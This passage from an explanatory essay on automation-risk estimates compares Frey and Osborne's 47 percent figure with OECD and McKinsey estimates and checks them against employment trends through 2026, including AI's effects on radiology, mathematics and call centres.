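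The US figure supports Arntz and colleagues, because it avoids their problem with candidate scores and is still close to 9 percent. But it doesn't rule out crowding just below the 70 percent cut-off. Across the 32 countries, another 32 percent of jobs scored between 50 and 70 percent, and the median job scored 48 percent. The headline figure therefore depends as much on the cut-off as on the jobs, since lowering the cut-off to 50 percent would raise the high-risk share from 14 to 46 percent.

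### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey answered both OECD studies in April 2018 on the website of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at their university. They objected that the 2016 study wasn't really task-based, because it also used sex, education and income. They wrote that, by its logic, a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi is less likely to be replaced by self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades.

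The objection is right in principle, but the size of the effect depends on the variable. For a job with a predicted score of 50 percent, the study's regression lowers the score by less than one point if the worker is a woman, and by about 12 points if the worker has the highest level of education instead of the lowest. Spending an extra 3 percent of working time influencing people lowers the score by about 3 points. Education could be a proxy for tasks that the survey missed, since a better-qualified accountant may well get the harder cases. Even so, two people who report identical tasks can receive quite different scores. PwC's model has the same feature. It put 61 percent of US finance and insurance jobs at high risk but only 32 percent of British ones, mainly because the American workers had less education.

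Osborne and Frey suggested that the 2018 study might have found a larger share at risk because it left out demographic variables. That explanation doesn't work for the United States, where the share was 10 percent without those variables and 9 percent with them. Sex, education and income probably don't explain the low US figure.

They also doubted that jobs within an occupation differ enough to matter. They argued that a taxi driver's or cashier's job is essentially the same everywhere, and that where tasks do vary, companies can simplify them to suit the machine. Farm labourers' work in 1900 varied slightly with soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. This is a reasonable argument about what employers might do over several decades, but it is less convincing for occupations such as bookkeeping clerk, where the Princeton survey found clear differences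 in how people work.

Osborne and Frey's stronger objection is that the 2018 study attributed its lower figure to variation within occupations but never showed how the scores were spread within any occupation. About seven years after the original paper, Frey told the New Statesman that the OECD still hadn't published "a single plot or figure" showing this.

Arntz and colleagues cite a German estimate that does not depend on the disputed regressions. Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes classified some 8,000 tasks by hand as automatable or not, calculated the automatable share for each of about 4,000 occupations, and put 15 percent of German workers at high risk. Arntz and colleagues count this as support for their own 12 percent, and suggest that such narrow occupations come close to describing individual jobs. But Dengler and Matthes counted only routine tasks as automatable, while Frey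 and Osborne thought that machines could already do many non-routine ones, such as driving. That difference could produce a low figure even if jobs within each occupation did not vary.

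## 2019 to 2026: What happened to the jobs and the estimates

In the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021), Georgieff and Milanez compared automation risk with employment growth in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. They took the job-level estimates that had put 14 percent of jobs at high risk and averaged them within 38 broad occupations. Employment grew by 6 percent on average in the riskier half of the occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half.

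The riskier half of occupations includes many jobs that were not at high risk. Even among food preparation assistants, the riskiest occupation, only about 50 percent of jobs were above the high-risk cut-off, and the average for all occupations was 18 percent. The growth rates also give every occupation equal weight, whatever its size. Calculated this way, employment grew by 12 percent, but the total number of people in work grew by only 8.4 percent.

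There were exceptions in both directions. Employment of food preparation assistants grew faster than that of any other occupation except information technology professionals. The OECD brief describes all the occupations that shrank as high-risk, but its chart shows that one of them, sales workers, had slightly below-average risk.

Employment in the riskier occupations may also have grown more slowly because some employers had fewer people to hire. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of the highly educated, and over the next seven years the low-educated share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points. Countries with more jobs at risk, however, did not have slower employment growth. The brief suggests that automation made firms more productive, which lowered prices and raised demand, but calls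 the evidence for this only suggestive.

### Frey and Osborne's scores since 2013

Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's scores against US employment from 2013 to 2018 and found that the scores added little to standard ways of predicting which occupations would shrink. ITIF extended the comparison to 2021 and found a correlation of −0.26 between an occupation's score and its employment growth. Insurance underwriters, with one of the highest scores, grew by 16.4 percent, while recreational therapists, with the lowest, shrank by 8.9 percent.

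Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared the scores with US employment from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in medium-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones.

These averages are fragile because they cover only 70 occupations, which the authors took from lists of those whose work overlaps most and least with what people do with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Each occupation again counts equally, so fashion and other models, whose numbers rose by 131 percent, affect the average as much as customer service representatives. Without models, the high-risk average falls to about −6 percent, the same as the medium-risk average. The low-risk group still did better than the other two, but the pandemic came in the middle of the period, and 16 occupations are a small sample.

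When the occupations are grouped instead by their overlap with Copilot, employment rose by 4 percent in those with the most overlap and fell by about 1 percent in those with the least. But Australia's employment department, DEWR, found that between November 2022 and February 2026 employment grew more slowly in the fifth of occupations most exposed to generative AI (5.6 percent) than in the least exposed fifth (9.5 percent). Both comparisons use newer measures of exposure, so neither tests the scores from the three original studies.

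### Why employment is a weak test of technical potential

Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, treated Frey and Osborne's result as a forecast of job losses and compared it with the US government's employment projections. Employment from 2010 to 2023 fitted the government's projections of gradual change much better, with little sign of mass displacement. That is good evidence against a forecast of mass job loss by the early 2020s, but Frey and Osborne had estimated what machines could do rather than how many jobs would be lost.

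Employers may not buy a machine that can do the work, or they may buy it and still hire more people. US radiologist employment grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, while AI got much better at reading scans. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 and uses hundreds of AI models to analyse images.

Occupations can also shrink for reasons other than automation. In Broady and colleagues' data, the number of roofers' helpers fell by 42 percent, but the number of roofers, who have a higher automation score, rose by 5 percent, so automation probably didn't cause the drop in helpers.

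Another problem is that these tests mostly check the order of the scores. If Frey and Osborne had halved every score, the correlation with employment growth would be the same, but no occupation would reach their 0.7 cutoff and the 47 percent would become zero. A correlation therefore can't show whether 47 or 9 percent is closer to the truth.

Employment data provide some evidence about whether work can be automated. If machines could cheaply and reliably do all the work in occupations that employ 47 percent of American workers, large effects on employment should eventually appear, and each year without them makes the claim harder to believe. But an estimate of automatability would be wrong only if the effects were missing because the machines don't work, not because they are too expensive or employers are slow to adopt them.

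### McKinsey's later estimates

McKinsey raised its estimate after chatbots based on large language models arrived. In June 2023, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* put the share of working time that existing technology could automate at 60 to 70 percent worldwide, up from about 50 percent in 2017. Most of the increase came from language. McKinsey had previously thought that machines might understand language as well as a median human by 2027 at the earliest, and it moved that date to 2023. (In 2015, Chui and his colleagues had estimated that this change alone would raise the US total from 45 to 58 percent.)

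The increase was mostly in office work. A chart in McKinsey's *Automatic for the people* shows that generative AI raised the automatable share of time spent dealing with customers and other outsiders from 24 to 45 percent, while predictable physical work went only from 72.5 to 73 percent. In the new scenarios, employers automate half of 2023's working time at some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, roughly a decade earlier than before.

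*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), which Chui co-wrote, estimated that technology could automate 57 percent of US working hours, with agents accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. In the report, "agents" means any machine that does non-physical work, including ordinary software, so the 44 percent covers more than AI agents in the usual sense.

| Year published | Working time that technology could automate (%) | Workforce |
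|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 46 | United States |
| 2017 | 49 | 46 countries |
| 2023 | 60 to 70 | World |
| 2025 | 57 (late scenario), 65 (early scenario) | United States |
| 2026 | 58 (late scenario) | Ten European countries |

McKinsey's headline estimate fell between 2023 and 2025 because the two figures cover different places and scenarios, not because machines became less capable. According to the notes to the 2025 report, the 57 percent figure is for the United States and comes from the later of two scenarios based on expert estimates. In the early scenario, the US figure is 65 percent and the global figure is 60 to 70 percent. The gap between 57 and 65 apparently reflects disagreement about what machines can already do.

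The best comparison is between the US figures, 46 percent in 2017 and 57 to 65 percent in 2025, because both are shares of working time and come from judging work activities one by one. But the difference of 11 to 19 points doesn't reflect technical progress alone. In 2017, the two categories of physical work took up 30 percent of US working time and contributed almost 18 points to the total. In 2025, physical activities took up 35 percent of the time, but the share robots could do contributed only 13 points. Machines presumably haven't got worse at physical work since 2017, so McKinsey must have sorted the activities differently or judged some of them more strictly, unless Americans now do a very different mix of physical work.

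*Agents, robots, and us* (Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues, May 2026) applied the method to ten European countries. Chui did not co-write this report, which shares its main title with the American one. It put the automatable share at 58 percent, 44 points from agents and 14 from robots, and repeated the US figures unchanged. Both reports assess technology as of 2024. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the figures for non-physical work are probably too low for the end of 2026.

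### How 57 percent of hours became 40 percent of jobs

When the 2025 report came out, some news outlets put a different number, 40%, in their headlines. The Times ran *AI could replace 40% of American jobs, says report* (2025), and Workplace Insight ran *AI and robotics could replace as many as 40 percent*.

The number comes from a part of the report that sorts occupations into seven groups, according to how much of their work people, agents and robots could do. Three of the groups have the highest potential for automation:

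| Group | Share of US workers (%) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly agents | 30 | Accountants, software developers, lawyers |
| Mostly robots | 8 | Stockers, welders, cooks |
| Agents and robots | 2 | Machine setters, bakers, library assistants |

Yee and colleagues wrote that these occupations "make up about 40 percent of total jobs", and that some of the work might be fully automated but people would still have to guide and check it. Robotics and Automation News (2025) similarly described 40 percent of jobs as being in "highly automatable categories". The other headlines treated the share of jobs in these occupations as the share that could be replaced, much as earlier readers had done with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.

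Like the 47 percent, the 40 percent includes everyone in an occupation once that occupation passes a cutoff, so it includes lawyers who spend their days in court. Lichtenberg (2025), in *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job*, used the 57 percent instead and correctly presented it as technical potential, but the headline is too reassuring. Yee and colleagues did not predict that workers would keep their jobs, and they said that whether new work would absorb displaced people was beyond the scope of their research.

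The link that Frey and Osborne found between low pay and automatability is also weaker in the 2025 report. Occupations that agents could mostly take over pay an average of $70,000 a year, compared with $71,000 for those that people would mostly keep.

### Frey and Osborne's reappraisal and a new OECD estimate

In September 2023, Frey and Osborne published *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal*, which revisited the three bottlenecks but did not calculate a new figure to replace the 47 percent. Frey (2023), in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, summarised the new position as a rule of thumb, "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated". In-person meetings would become more valuable, especially in long-standing relationships, while routine transactions with strangers would be easier to automate.

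They also expected language models to keep producing false information, so most firms would have a person check the output. Osborne argued that this would confine generative AI to work where mistakes do little harm, such as customer service or warehousing, and keep it out of driving for the time being. They were even more sceptical about creative work. Frey told Fortune that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs", because AI does best when people know what they want to optimise, and nobody can specify that goal for something entirely new. Without major breakthroughs in AI, Frey expected the bottlenecks identified in 2013 to remain for the foreseeable future.

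The OECD stopped using Frey and Osborne's labels. Lassébie and Quintini (2022) asked AI experts how far machines could replicate about 100 skills and abilities, then used O\*NET to see which occupations depend on them. With this method, the OECD's *Employment Outlook* for 2023 put about 27 percent of employment in the occupations at highest risk. The increase from the OECD's 2018 estimate of 14 percent doesn't mean that the risk doubled, because the older figure counts individual jobs above a 70 percent cut-off, while the newer one counts everyone in the riskiest occupations. The newer figure is therefore more like Frey and Osborne's.

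### Old judgements and present AI

Perception and manipulation has held up best of the three bottlenecks. Yee and colleagues still judged that most physical work needs dexterity and awareness of surroundings that machines can't reliably match. The humanoid robots they describe cost $150,000 to $500,000 each and mostly run for two to four hours on a charge.

The other two bottlenecks, creative and social intelligence, look weaker. Frey and Osborne gave writers and authors a 0.038 probability of automation, but by 2024 the occupation was among those whose work overlapped most with what people did with Copilot. That overlap includes helping a writer as well as doing the writing, and the number of writers rose by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024. For social intelligence, Broady and colleagues cite a University of Geneva study in which language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence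 and people averaged about 56 percent. Choosing the right answer on a test is easier than calming an angry customer, but machines couldn't do either in 2013.

Mathematics is harder to reconcile with the creative bottleneck. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians as an example of workers it protected, and their classifier gave the occupation a 0.047 probability of automation. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

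The proof shows that AI can do a large part of a task that needs originality at the highest level, and it is plainly a breakthrough, not a sequel. But part of Frey's argument survives. A proof has a clear goal, and a computer can check whether the result is correct, so nobody had to explain to the machine what would count as valuable. Frey and Osborne had argued that creative work is hard to automate because that explanation is hard to give. There is no such check for deciding which conjectures are worth proving, and mathematicians had chosen the Riemann hypothesis long before.

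The occupation's future is still uncertain after the proof. Mathematicians also choose problems, teach, and advise colleagues in other fields, and Frey and Osborne's rule was to label an occupation automatable only if machines could do all of its tasks. Employment figures can't settle the question yet. The number of US mathematicians fell by 16 percent between 2019 and 2024, but that was before the proof, and the occupation is so small that a few employers can change the total noticeably.

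In customer service, by contrast, employment has begun to fall, but the cause is uncertain. In 2017, McKinsey put the automation potential of customer service representatives in manufacturing below 30 percent. Frey and Osborne had given customer service representatives in general a score of 0.55, or medium risk. Language models can now answer many of the questions these workers handle, so McKinsey's figure is almost certainly too low for present technology, even if it was reasonable at the time.

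Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. That timing is consistent with automation, but the decline could have other causes, such as weaker demand or customers using websites instead of phoning. Call centres also employ people in several occupations and serve many industries, so their total employment is weak evidence about the representatives in manufacturing whom McKinsey assessed. The workers who left are not necessarily out of work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call centre workers who changed jobs moved into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.
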